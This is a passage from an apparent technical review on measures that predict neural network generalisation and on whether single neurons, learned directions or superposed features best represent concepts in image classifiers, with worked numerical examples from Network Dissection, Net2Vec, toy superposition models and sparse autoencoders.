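Dziugaite and colleagues object to judging a measure by its average across experimental settings. A measure that orders every pair correctly in nine settings and every pair wrongly in a tenth averages 90 per cent, but a theory of generalisation that is consistently wrong in one setting is incomplete.

Researchers tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. In each comparison, they changed one hyperparameter, such as increasing depth from three to four layers, and trained ten networks with each value. Pairing every network in one group with every network in the other gave 100 pairs, enough to tell whether a measure failed consistently or by chance. They discarded comparisons in which the networks' accuracies were too close to tell apart, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

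Dziugaite and colleagues found that every measure they tested was wrong every time in at least one comparison. One measure related to sharpness predicted well the effect of going from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. An average over all changes in depth would have hidden this failure.

This standard is harsh because a single bad comparison is enough to fail it. It suits a theory of why networks generalise, but someone choosing a network would probably care more about the average result across comparisons, provided those comparisons resembled their own.

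Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's results are enough for only part of this test. Both c1 and c3 do better than guessing, even on the hyperparameters they handle worst. c1 does worst on batch size, where it orders about 34 per cent of pairs wrongly. The highest error rate for c3 on any of the three sets of networks is 27 per cent, for weight decay on the superclass networks.

These figures are still averages over many comparisons. Each comparison of batch size used one network per configuration, so we can't tell whether c1 fails consistently in some comparisons. Training ten networks per configuration would settle this, but would take 1,920 networks for the CIFAR-100 superclasses alone. Morcos and colleagues reported a single correlation for the area under the ablation curve, which could also hide a failure on one hyperparameter.

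A measure can also change greatly when the network's accuracy barely does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and computed the path norm for training sets of different sizes. With one optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and followed no steady trend, although test error was similar. The path norm also kept changing after the network had reached 100 per cent training accuracy.

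Such measures are fragile partly because they depend on the size of the weights, which can change without affecting any prediction. The neuron-based measures c1 and c3 avoid this problem, because rescaling a neuron's pre-activations doesn't change either score. They could still be fragile in other ways, and the tests that Zhang and Louis propose would be a good way to find out.

### The 2020 competition

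The organisers of the 2020 competition asked entrants to write a program that predicts generalisation in networks the entrants had never seen. Each program received a trained network and its training images, and returned a number meant to be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The networks had no skip connections, and test accuracy could differ by up to 20 points between networks with the same architecture.

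Jiang, Foret and colleagues scored each competition entry by conditional mutual information. They compared the entry's ordering of pairs of networks with the true ordering, within groups of networks that shared certain hyperparameters. They then divided the result by its highest possible value and kept the lowest figure over different choices of shared hyperparameters.

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which multiplies two numbers. The first is the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. For two classes, it is the sum of their spreads divided by the distance between their centres, so two classes with spreads of 1 and centres 4 apart have an index of (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The second number is the error rate on equal blends of two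 training images with the same label. A low product predicts a small gap.

The table gives the winner's score on each task, multiplied by 100. It also lists another of the winner's measures, which estimates how far blended images lie from the boundary between classes. The last four tasks decided the competition.

| Images | Type of network | Winning entry | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
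| CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| House numbers | Network in Network | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| CINIC-10 | Convolutional, batch normalisation | 31.79 | 43.22 |
| CINIC-10 | Convolutional, no batch normalisation | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| Flowers | Network in Network | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| Pets | Network in Network | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| Clothing | VGG-like | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | Network in Network | 25.86 | 20.78 |

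If an entry is equally reliable in every group of networks, a score of 44 means it puts about 87 per cent of pairs in the right order, and a score of 9 means about 68 per cent. On the first CIFAR-10 task, the winning entry did no better than guessing. The ranking also depends on which tasks are counted. The winning entry averages 22.9 over the final four tasks, against 13.9 for the distance measure, but over all eight tasks the distance measure is slightly ahead, at 22.7 against 21.4.

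Natekar and Sharma's winning entry measures clustering across a whole layer and errors in the network's output on blended images, without selecting any neurons. They also report that 1 per cent of the training images is enough for a reasonable estimate.

### Should classes be tight or spread out?

The winning entry favours networks whose classes are tight, while c3 favours networks in which some neurons vary a lot within a class. A layer can have both properties because c3 uses only the highest-scoring neurons. Suppose there are 20 equally common classes, and each has its own neuron with an activation of 4 on half the images of that class and 0 on all other images. Each neuron splits its class into two clear groups, which gives the class a spread of 2 and the neuron a very high c3 score. If the layer's other neurons place the class centres 20 apart without adding any spread, the Davies–Bouldin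 index is only about (2 + 2) / 20 = 0.2, because the classes are tight compared with the distances between them.

This can't be the full explanation, because c3 still ranked residual networks well when it averaged over nearly half the neurons in the smallest networks. The choice of layer may also matter. c3 can draw on neurons from any layer, whereas Natekar and Sharma computed the index from the first layer because the architectures varied so much. On the first CIFAR-10 task, the index alone scored 1.76 when computed from the first layer and 25.22 when computed from the third-from-last layer.

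The blending tests also seem to conflict. In the winning entry, errors on blends within a class suggest lower test accuracy, while in Carbonnelle's output-based measure, c0, a drop in confidence between subclasses suggests higher test accuracy. A network could satisfy both tests if it was less confident on a blend of a rose and a tulip but still classified it as "flower".

One could compare c3 and the Davies–Bouldin index directly by computing both at each layer of the same networks. The competition released 150 networks to entrants for practice, so this might not require training new ones.

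### From a ranking to a gap

In *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) used ablation to estimate the gap between training and test accuracy. For each class, they ranked the neurons in a late layer by how active they were on that class's training images. They then removed neurons one after another, once starting with the most active and once with the least active.

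The first quantity measures how many neurons a class depends on. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons, and the network can no longer recognise a class after losing its 100 most active neurons but recognises it best when only the 50 most active remain. The quantity is then (100 + 50) / (2 × 500) = 0.15. In a network that has memorised its labels, both numbers might be 300, which gives 0.6. The second quantity is the area between two accuracy curves, one for removing the most active neurons first and one for removing the least active first. This area tends to be larger in networks that generalise well, because removing their most active neurons first does far more damage.

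They trained 80 VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100, many with partly shuffled labels, and used 72 of them to fit a linear formula that estimates the gap from the two quantities. Its estimates for those 72 had a correlation of 0.979 with the true gaps. On the eight networks left out of the fit, which are a fairer test, the squared errors added up to 0.023, so the typical error was √(0.023 / 8), or about 5 percentage points. Testing a network on fewer than 100 labelled images would be about as precise.

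The networks' test errors ranged from 29 to 99 per cent, mostly because of the shuffled labels. A prediction error of 5 points matters less over such a wide range than among networks of similar accuracy. Fitting the formula also requires dozens of networks with known test accuracy, and therefore a labelled test set. Zhao and Zhang's method makes sense only if the same formula works for many later networks.

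### Estimating accuracy without labels

A network's outputs on unlabelled images are the same whatever the correct labels are. Any estimate based on the outputs alone must therefore assume something about how they relate to accuracy, and it can be wrong if that assumption stops being true.

The confidence-threshold method needs some labelled images from the original distribution and a larger set of new, unlabelled ones. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 labelled images correctly. We choose a threshold, say 0.7, that the network's confidence exceeds on exactly 800 of the 1,000. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 3,250 of 5,000 new images, its estimated accuracy on the new images is 65 per cent. With samples of these sizes, sampling error alone would be 1 to 2 percentage points.

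The method assumes that the classifier still makes as many high-confidence mistakes as low-confidence correct predictions on the new images. If 1,000 of the 3,250 are high-confidence mistakes of a kind that didn't occur among the labelled images, the true accuracy could be as low as 45 per cent, and nothing in the estimate would indicate this.

Estimating accuracy from the agreement between two networks requires no labels beyond those used to train them. We train the same architecture twice from different random starts and use the share of new images on which the two networks disagree to estimate their error rate. The estimate is exact when the share of retrained networks giving each answer matches the share of images for which that answer is correct. Suppose that, for each image in a group, 80 per cent of retrained networks answer "cat" and 20 per cent answer "dog". Two of them agree with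 probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 80 per cent of these images are cats and 20 per cent are dogs, a network is also right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If two networks disagree on 12 per cent of 10,000 images, their disagreement gives an estimated error of 12 per cent, with a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points. At least one network is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error must be at least 6 per cent. Disagreement sets no upper limit on the error, because the networks can make the same mistakes. If both give the same wrong answer on another 20 per cent of images, their average error is at least 26 per cent, more than twice the estimate. This is a serious risk when the test images differ from the training images, because networks trained on the same photographs may rely on the same misleading backgrounds.

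### Neuron activation coverage

Among methods designed for changed images, *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to using single neurons. It measures how much of each neuron's range the training images cover. A state that these images rarely produce may hide a mistake, just as an untested line of code may.

The method first multiplies a neuron's output, z, by its influence on the network's confidence, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

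state = σ(z × ∂D/∂z)

D is the divergence between equal probabilities for all classes and the network's actual probabilities, and σ is the sigmoid function. If κ(s) is how densely the training images fill state s, the coverage of that state is:

coverage(s) = min(κ(s), r) / r

The constant r is the density that counts as full coverage. Liu and colleagues score a network by averaging the coverage over all states and then over all neurons. Suppose we divide a neuron's range into ten equal intervals. If six have full coverage, two have half and two have none, the neuron scores 0.7.

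The coverage score is computed from the training images alone, without their labels, and it ranks networks rather than estimating their accuracy on a new set. Liu and colleagues tested it on DomainBed, a benchmark in which networks train on some styles of image and are then tested on another. They report a positive correlation between coverage and accuracy across architectures and datasets. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, coverage had an 11.61 per cent higher rank correlation with accuracy on the new style than accuracy on labelled, held-out images of the original kind did.

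The score tends to be higher for broadly active neurons than for sparse, class-selective ones. An output of zero always gives a state of 0.5, so a neuron that outputs zero on 99 per cent of images has nearly all its states in one interval. With r = 0.5 and the remaining images spread evenly over the other nine intervals, it scores only about 0.12, although its class selectivity index might be close to 1. The result depends on r, because a few stray activations count as coverage when r is very low, and groups of similar training images can dominate the score when r is very high.

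Coverage can also flag individual unfamiliar images, because they tend to produce rare states. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, a handwritten digit had lower coverage than a familiar image about 93 per cent of the time. For photographs of scenes, this fell to 73 per cent, while another method reached 83 per cent. A network doesn't necessarily misclassify an unfamiliar image, so the share of flagged images is not an estimate of the error rate.

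### Vision transformers and pretrained models

Coverage is the only one of these neuron-based predictors with a reported result on a vision transformer. There appear to be no published tests of c1, c3 or the area under the ablation curve on transformers or large pretrained models. These three measures were mostly tested on networks that fitted the training images almost perfectly, which a large pretrained model may not do.

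Two studies suggest that success on small networks may not carry over to pretrained models. In *A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2025) tested five convolutional versions of CLIP and eight EfficientNets on noisy images and unfamiliar classes as well as ordinary ones. Most of the theoretical measures they checked did not track the models' performance. Because that performance covered more than test accuracy, this result doesn't show that the measures fail at their original task.

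Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, fine-tuned six pretrained networks on 15 classes from CIFAR-100, then measured how well their layers separated five kinds of flower not among those classes. Accuracy on the 15 classes rose during training, but separation of the flowers often levelled off or fell. The layer that separated the flowers best was often in the middle of the network, though in one transformer, Swin, it was the last. Dyballa and colleagues measured whole layers rather than single neurons, but they measured separation between groups that the network was never trained to tell apart, as c1 does. c1 might therefore predict performance on new classes better than it predicts ordinary test accuracy.

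The table lists what each method needs besides the trained network, and what it returns.

| Method | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | New labelled images | Accuracy |
| c1 | Training images with subclass labels | Ranking |
| c3 | Training images with class labels | Ranking |
| Area under the ablation curve | Training images with class labels | Ranking |
| Sharpness | Training images with class labels | Ranking |
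| Winning competition entry | Training images with class labels | Ranking |
| Zhao and Zhang's ablation formula | Training images with class labels, and dozens of networks with known gaps | Gap |
| Confidence threshold | Labelled images of the original kind and new unlabelled images | Accuracy |
| Agreement | A second trained network and new unlabelled images | Accuracy |
| Neuron activation coverage | Training images without labels | Ranking |

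## Do single neurons carry more meaning than arbitrary directions?

In image classifiers, single neurons usually match recognisable concepts better than random directions do, but directions fitted to a concept usually match it better still. A selective neuron can therefore be meaningful without being the only or best representation of a concept. This affects measures such as c1, c3 and the area under the ablation curve, which depend on how a network divides its activity among individual neurons.

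### Rotating a layer

A layer of 256 neurons turns each image into 256 activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but preserves the distances between points and loses no information. In a layer of two neurons, for example, rotating the axes 45 degrees clockwise changes the coordinates (3, 1) to about (1.41, 2.83), and rotating the axes back recovers (3, 1).

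The next layer can perform the reverse rotation as part of its own weighted sums. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, g for the rest of the network, Q for the rotation and Qᵀ for its reverse. Then:

g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

The rotated network gives the same answer as the original for every image, so it has the same test accuracy, although its coordinates may look nothing like the original neurons. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) illustrates this with a network of two linear layers. If a network's representation can rotate freely in this way, a single neuron is as arbitrary as any other direction.

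### How a nonlinearity can favour the neurons' axes

Most networks apply a nonlinear function such as the ReLU to each neuron separately, so the result depends on the axes. The ReLU turns pre-activations of (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU does not change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). Researchers use the term "privileged basis" for axes that a network's design singles out in this way.

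In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) explain how the ReLU might make single neurons meaningful. With three neurons, the signs of the pre-activations divide the space into eight regions. The ReLU leaves the all-positive region unchanged and reduces the all-negative one to zero. It flattens three regions onto planes shared by two neurons and collapses the other three onto the axes of single neurons. In each of those last three regions, only one neuron is active, so it alone has to represent every image there. Klindt and colleagues therefore expected neurons that fire while others are silent to be easier to interpret. In their data, neurons whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer tended to be harder to interpret.

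*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose a task is hard enough that a network must use the nonlinearity on every axis of a layer. If two such networks differ only by a linear transformation in that layer and the next, their individual axes must match. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested for such matches by comparing networks before and after rotating one of them. It found that the axes of networks with different architectures and training data line up more closely than expected by chance.

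*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) points out that a privileged axis can still have several meanings. For example, a network may depend on a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The same paper finds a slight preference for the original axes in a part of language models that has no per-neuron nonlinearity, so the nonlinearity may not fully explain the preference. The preference is much stronger in vision networks.

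### Do random directions look meaningful?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that single neurons carry no more meaning than random directions. They found the held-out images that most activated single neurons, then did the same for random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron's top images shared a diagonal stroke, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for a neuron or a random direction also seemed related to one another. They concluded that a layer's meaning lies in its whole activation space rather than in its individual neurons.

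However, they judged the images by eye and gave no score. Top images are also a weak test in a layer that has already grouped images by class. Suppose the images of ten digits form ten tight clusters. One cluster will lie furthest along any direction we choose, so the top images will all show the same digit. They would look coherent even if the network didn't use that direction.

### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

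In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5 per cent of positions across the collection. They enlarged the neuron's feature map to the size of the image and highlighted everything above the threshold.

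The score, called intersection over union, is the area shared by the highlighted region and the concept, divided by the total area they cover together. If a neuron highlights 100 pixels, a lamp covers 300 and they share 80, the score is 80 / (100 + 300 − 80) = 0.25. Bau and colleagues added up both areas over the whole collection before dividing, and counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if it scored above 0.04.

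This threshold is lenient, because a highlighted region and a concept of the same size need to share only about 8 per cent of their area. But 0.04 is still well above chance, since a neuron that highlighted 0.5 per cent of positions at random would score at most about 0.005. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

Human raters also checked the automatic labels. For neurons in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that people had already found interpretable, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

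The main test applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a network trained to recognise scenes. The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original. Smaller rotations removed fewer concepts. This contradicts the idea that most directions are equally meaningful. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports a similar drop in networks trained on scenes and on objects.

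The rotation experiment shows that meaningful directions are rare and that neurons are among them more often than chance would predict, but it doesn't show that neurons are the best directions. A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons mixes all of them, and its largest weight averages only about 0.19, compared with 1 for a direction that follows a single neuron. If the network stored "lamp" in a combination of five neurons, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it.

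### What rotation means for neuron-based predictors

Bau and colleagues also tested how useful each network's last convolutional layer was for a new task, recognising human actions. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better. But the kind of linear classifier the researchers used would do exactly as well on a rotated layer, which has far fewer detectors. The number of detectors can therefore indicate useful information without making it useful.

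Rotating a layer could also change c1, c3 and the area under the ablation curve without changing test accuracy. These measures can therefore rank networks only if training aligns the networks' neurons with meaningful features to a similar degree. This is plausible for networks with the same architecture and similar training, but less certain across different architectures.

Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet, for example, greatly reduced the number of concept detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, although they did not test this directly. Their explanation would also fit the lower class selectivity that Morcos and colleagues found in networks with batch normalisation.

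When Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of neurons in the fifth convolutional layer, many more detectors appeared, but accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts. A network can therefore have more meaningful neurons because a layer is wider, without being more accurate.

### Removing neurons and removing directions

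A direction can match a concept without affecting the network's answers, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the rotation test using ablation. They rotated a layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the layer back, which removes one random direction and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. In AlexNet and ResNet-18, they compared the damage from removing random directions with the damage from removing single neurons.

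Removing a neuron usually lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. It also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that it was visible only on a magnified scale. Neurons are therefore more specialised than random directions, even though the network as a whole barely depends on any one of them.

Rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared activations for any image. An average random direction therefore carries as much activity as an average neuron, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. The neurons' greater effect must come from how they distribute that activity. A neuron that is inactive on most images concentrates its activity on a few, so removing it can seriously damage accuracy on a few classes. A random direction mixes many neurons, so removing it spreads the damage more evenly.

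### Directions fitted to a concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made a harder comparison by using learned directions instead of random ones. For each Broden concept, they learned how much weight to give each filter in a layer, then compared this combination with the best single filter on two tasks: marking the concept's pixels (682 concepts) and deciding whether an image contains the concept (1,189 concepts). They chose the best filter on training images and tested both methods on new ones.

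In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts on the first task and 88.1 per cent on the second. Even in the first layer, the figures were 91.6 and 87.8 per cent. For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best filter.

A combination of filters can match the best single filter by giving the others no weight, so it should rarely do worse if there are enough training images. In most cases where it did worse, there were too few. Of the 133 concepts on which it did worse at the second task in the fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than the number of concepts on which the combination did better.

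The number of filters needed depended on the concept and the task. For marking a concept's pixels, performance peaked with 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For deciding whether an image contains a concept, performance levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories, though scenes needed only about 15. Agrawal and colleagues found similar figures for object classes.

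Many filters also served several concepts. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It wasn't enough to identify any of the three animals, though we could call it a detector for "torso of a farm animal". The layer had 256 filters for 1,189 concepts, so not every concept could have its own filter.

Fong and Vedaldi also found a problem with relying on a neuron's top images. The best single filter for dogs missed the dog entirely in many photographs, often because its activation never reached the threshold. The learned combination of filters marked dogs well even in most of the photographs where it did relatively poorly. AlexNet's monarch butterfly unit has the same weakness as the single dog filter.

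For about 82 per cent of concepts in the fifth layer, but only 47 per cent in the first, filters that matched the concept better on their own also tended to have larger weights in the combination. Someone looking for where a network represents dogs could therefore reasonably start with its most dog-selective neurons, then check how much the others add.

The results of Network Dissection and Net2Vec are compatible because neurons can be better than random directions and worse than fitted ones. Leavitt and Morcos found the same for class selectivity, as the neurons in a layer were always less selective than the most selective set of directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly reports that principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, explained AlexNet more completely than neurons did and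 were easier to interpret.

### Automated judges

A direction fitted to a labelled concept will match that label, so a fairer question is whether people find directions easier to understand than single neurons when the directions are found without concept labels. To study this, Klindt and colleagues used judgements that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected in 2023, instead of recruiting participants. Zimmermann and colleagues had shown people nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that weakly activated it, then asked them which of two new images would also activate it strongly.

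Klindt and colleagues automated the task with a measure of visual similarity computed by another network. The measure matched human choices moderately well in the early layers of ResNet-50, scoring at most 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It matched them less well in later layers, so they limited their main analysis to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

They grouped the layer's activations into 256 clusters, matching the number of neurons, and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. The top five images for each direction looked more alike than those for each neuron. The directions also did better in the automated version of the choice task, whether similarity was measured by colour, visual structure or class label. Adding two neurons usually made the result harder to interpret, but a good fraction of pairs became clearer. The neurons that were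 already easy to interpret gained least.

Clustering has a built-in advantage here because similar images tend to produce similar activations even in an untrained network. Klindt and colleagues found that directions also beat neurons in untrained networks, so the gap isn't evidence that training stored meaningful features in those directions. The growth of the gap during training would be more informative.

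### Tests with people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used human participants to compare neurons with learned directions. They recruited 481 people online, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on learned directions. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine contrasting ones, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first group.

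Researchers tested 80 neurons from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and paired every neuron with a learned direction. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and split the whole layer's activations on those images into ten non-negative patterns. They used the pattern that was most often the strongest as the direction. If a neuron responded to both dogs and wheels, for example, this could isolate the dogs.

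In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the answer without recognising the pattern. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, participants could reject the new image that showed a monkey. In the second and third experiments, the contrasting images came from the same or related categories, which reduced this problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

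| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, related categories | 76.2 | 85.1 | 8.9 |
| VGG-16, related categories | 77.1 | 81.5 | 4.4 |

All three differences were statistically significant. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise a pattern, 76.2 per cent correct would mean they recognised it in about 52 per cent of trials, and 85.1 per cent would mean about 70 per cent. Neurons were therefore often understandable, but learned directions were clearly easier to understand. The conversion is rough. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that people can use elimination in this kind of task and the true level of chance differs between models.

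To check that the directions were relevant to the network's answers, Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the score for an image's class was to each direction and to its paired neuron. The two were about equally important in ResNet-50, and the directions were slightly more important in VGG-16. The directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no reliable trend. This is a problem for anyone studying class-selective neurons, which are most common in those layers.

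The choice between neurons and directions also changed which network looked better. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG-16 when participants saw learned directions, at 85.1 against 81.5 per cent, but there was no significant difference when they saw neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to how widely each network spreads its patterns. They measured the spread with this score, where p is the number of neurons and d is the list of their weights in a direction:

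alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights, and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A single neuron scores 1, and an equal mix of all the neurons scores 0. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16, so neither network's directions were close to single neurons. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction that weighted 100 neurons equally and gave the rest no weight would score 0.40, and one that used about 86 would score 0.45.

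A measure that scores only neurons could therefore underrate a network that spreads its features across more neurons. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer avoided much of this risk by comparing residual networks only with each other, and VGG networks only with each other. They did not test a ranking that mixed the two types, which might be less reliable.

Colin and colleagues tested only two networks and found that some trials still allowed shortcuts. They also fitted each direction to the top images of one neuron, so the results don't show how understandable a set of directions would be if it had to account for the whole layer. Picking the most common pattern out of ten probably favoured coherent images.

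### Describing monkey neurons in words

Neuroscientists have the same dispute about the brain. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area of the monkey brain, and 205 in V4, a later one. They used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's response, to find the 15 most activating images for each neuron among 1.2 million photographs. An AI model wrote a short description of what those images had in common, and an image generator drew new pictures from the description. One V4 neuron responded most strongly to round, glossy, eye-like shapes.

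In both areas, 96.1 per cent of neurons had a predicted response to their best new picture that was above the 95th percentile for photographs, after small adjustments to the picture's position, size and angle. For random photographs adjusted in the same way, only 8 to 9 per cent did. The descriptions therefore captured something that drives the neurons strongly, although the responses are the digital twin's predictions, not new recordings.

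For many neurons, the images that activate them least can also be described in words. Among V4 neurons with enough background activity to suppress, pictures made from these descriptions pushed the responses of 97.6 per cent below the 5th percentile. The figure for V1 was only 56.6 per cent, possibly because fine differences in angle and spacing are hard to put into words. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that such V4 neurons respond in a graded way between their most and least activating images. A label based only on the most activating images would miss half of this range.

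These results show that many biological neurons have a describable preference, but Lad and colleagues say the results don't settle whether single neurons or populations are the better unit. Their study did not test directions. Klindt and colleagues tested them using recordings from 449 sites in a later visual area of the monkey brain, and found that clusters of activity were easier to interpret than single sites. Researchers could compare neurons and clusters directly by generating descriptions for both from the same recordings and testing them on the same digital twin.

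## What follows if a network holds more features than it has neurons?

If a network holds more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons, and many neurons will respond to several unrelated things. Measures that score single neurons can miss features that no neuron represents alone. Sparse autoencoders can recover some of these features as directions, but what they recover depends on their design and sometimes on their random starting weights. Among the largest models studied so far, bigger models have more neurons that recur from one model to another. These neurons are also more selective in bigger models, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

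### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear or a curved edge. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer neurons and then recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is an adjustable constant for each feature. Superposition means the network stores more features than it has neurons.

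The best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two neurons is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart, such as A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap between A and B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs have the same overlap. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and applies the ReLU. The table shows the outputs with b = 0 when each feature is either absent or present at a strength of 1.

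| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Readings before the ReLU (A, B, C) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone, because the ReLU removes the negative overlaps. Errors arise only when features appear together. If each feature independently appears in 5 per cent of images, two or more coincide in only 0.7 per cent of images. The triangle's average squared error is then about 0.004 per image, compared with 0.05 for a network that gives A and B a neuron each and ignores C. If each feature appears in half the images, the triangle's error rises to 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.50 from ignoring C. Without the ReLU, the overlaps would cause errors even for single features, and Elhage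 and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains from superposition.

The first neuron in this example responds to all three features, and the second responds to B and C in opposite ways. Both neurons are polysemantic, and rotating the triangle can't change that, because each neuron will still respond to at least two features. A feature has no effect on a neuron only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the neuron's axis, and at most one of the three directions can be perpendicular to the same axis.

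Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a neuron each feature gets:

share of feature i = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to a length of 1. In the triangle, each of the three features gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a neuron, for a total of two neurons. With five features of differing importance and two neurons, the network stored only the two most important when features were common. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Larger layers can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

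Features that never appeared together tended to end up in opposite directions, where sharing causes the least interference. An ImageNet photograph has only one label, so features of different classes may be good candidates for sharing a neuron. Such sharing would barely lower the class selectivity index. A neuron that responded equally to five of 1,000 classes, and to nothing else, would still have an index of 0.99.

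Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested one of the underlying ideas, that a network represents a combination of things by adding their directions. They added a vision transformer's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with the activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, including real photographs of a dog and a cat, the sum was significantly more similar to the activations for the combined image than the activations for the two separate images were to each other. Adding the raw pixels gave no such result. This supports the view that features are directions, but it doesn't show that the network has more features than neurons.

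### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network, which they leave unchanged. If v is the list of activations in a layer, the simplest version computes:

z = ReLU(W_enc(v − b))

v̂ = W_dec z + b

The list z has one value for each autoencoder unit, and there are usually several times as many units as neurons in the layer. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original layer, and the reconstruction v̂ adds up these directions in proportion to z. Training minimises:

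loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, with a strength set by λ, so the autoencoder has to represent each image with few active units.

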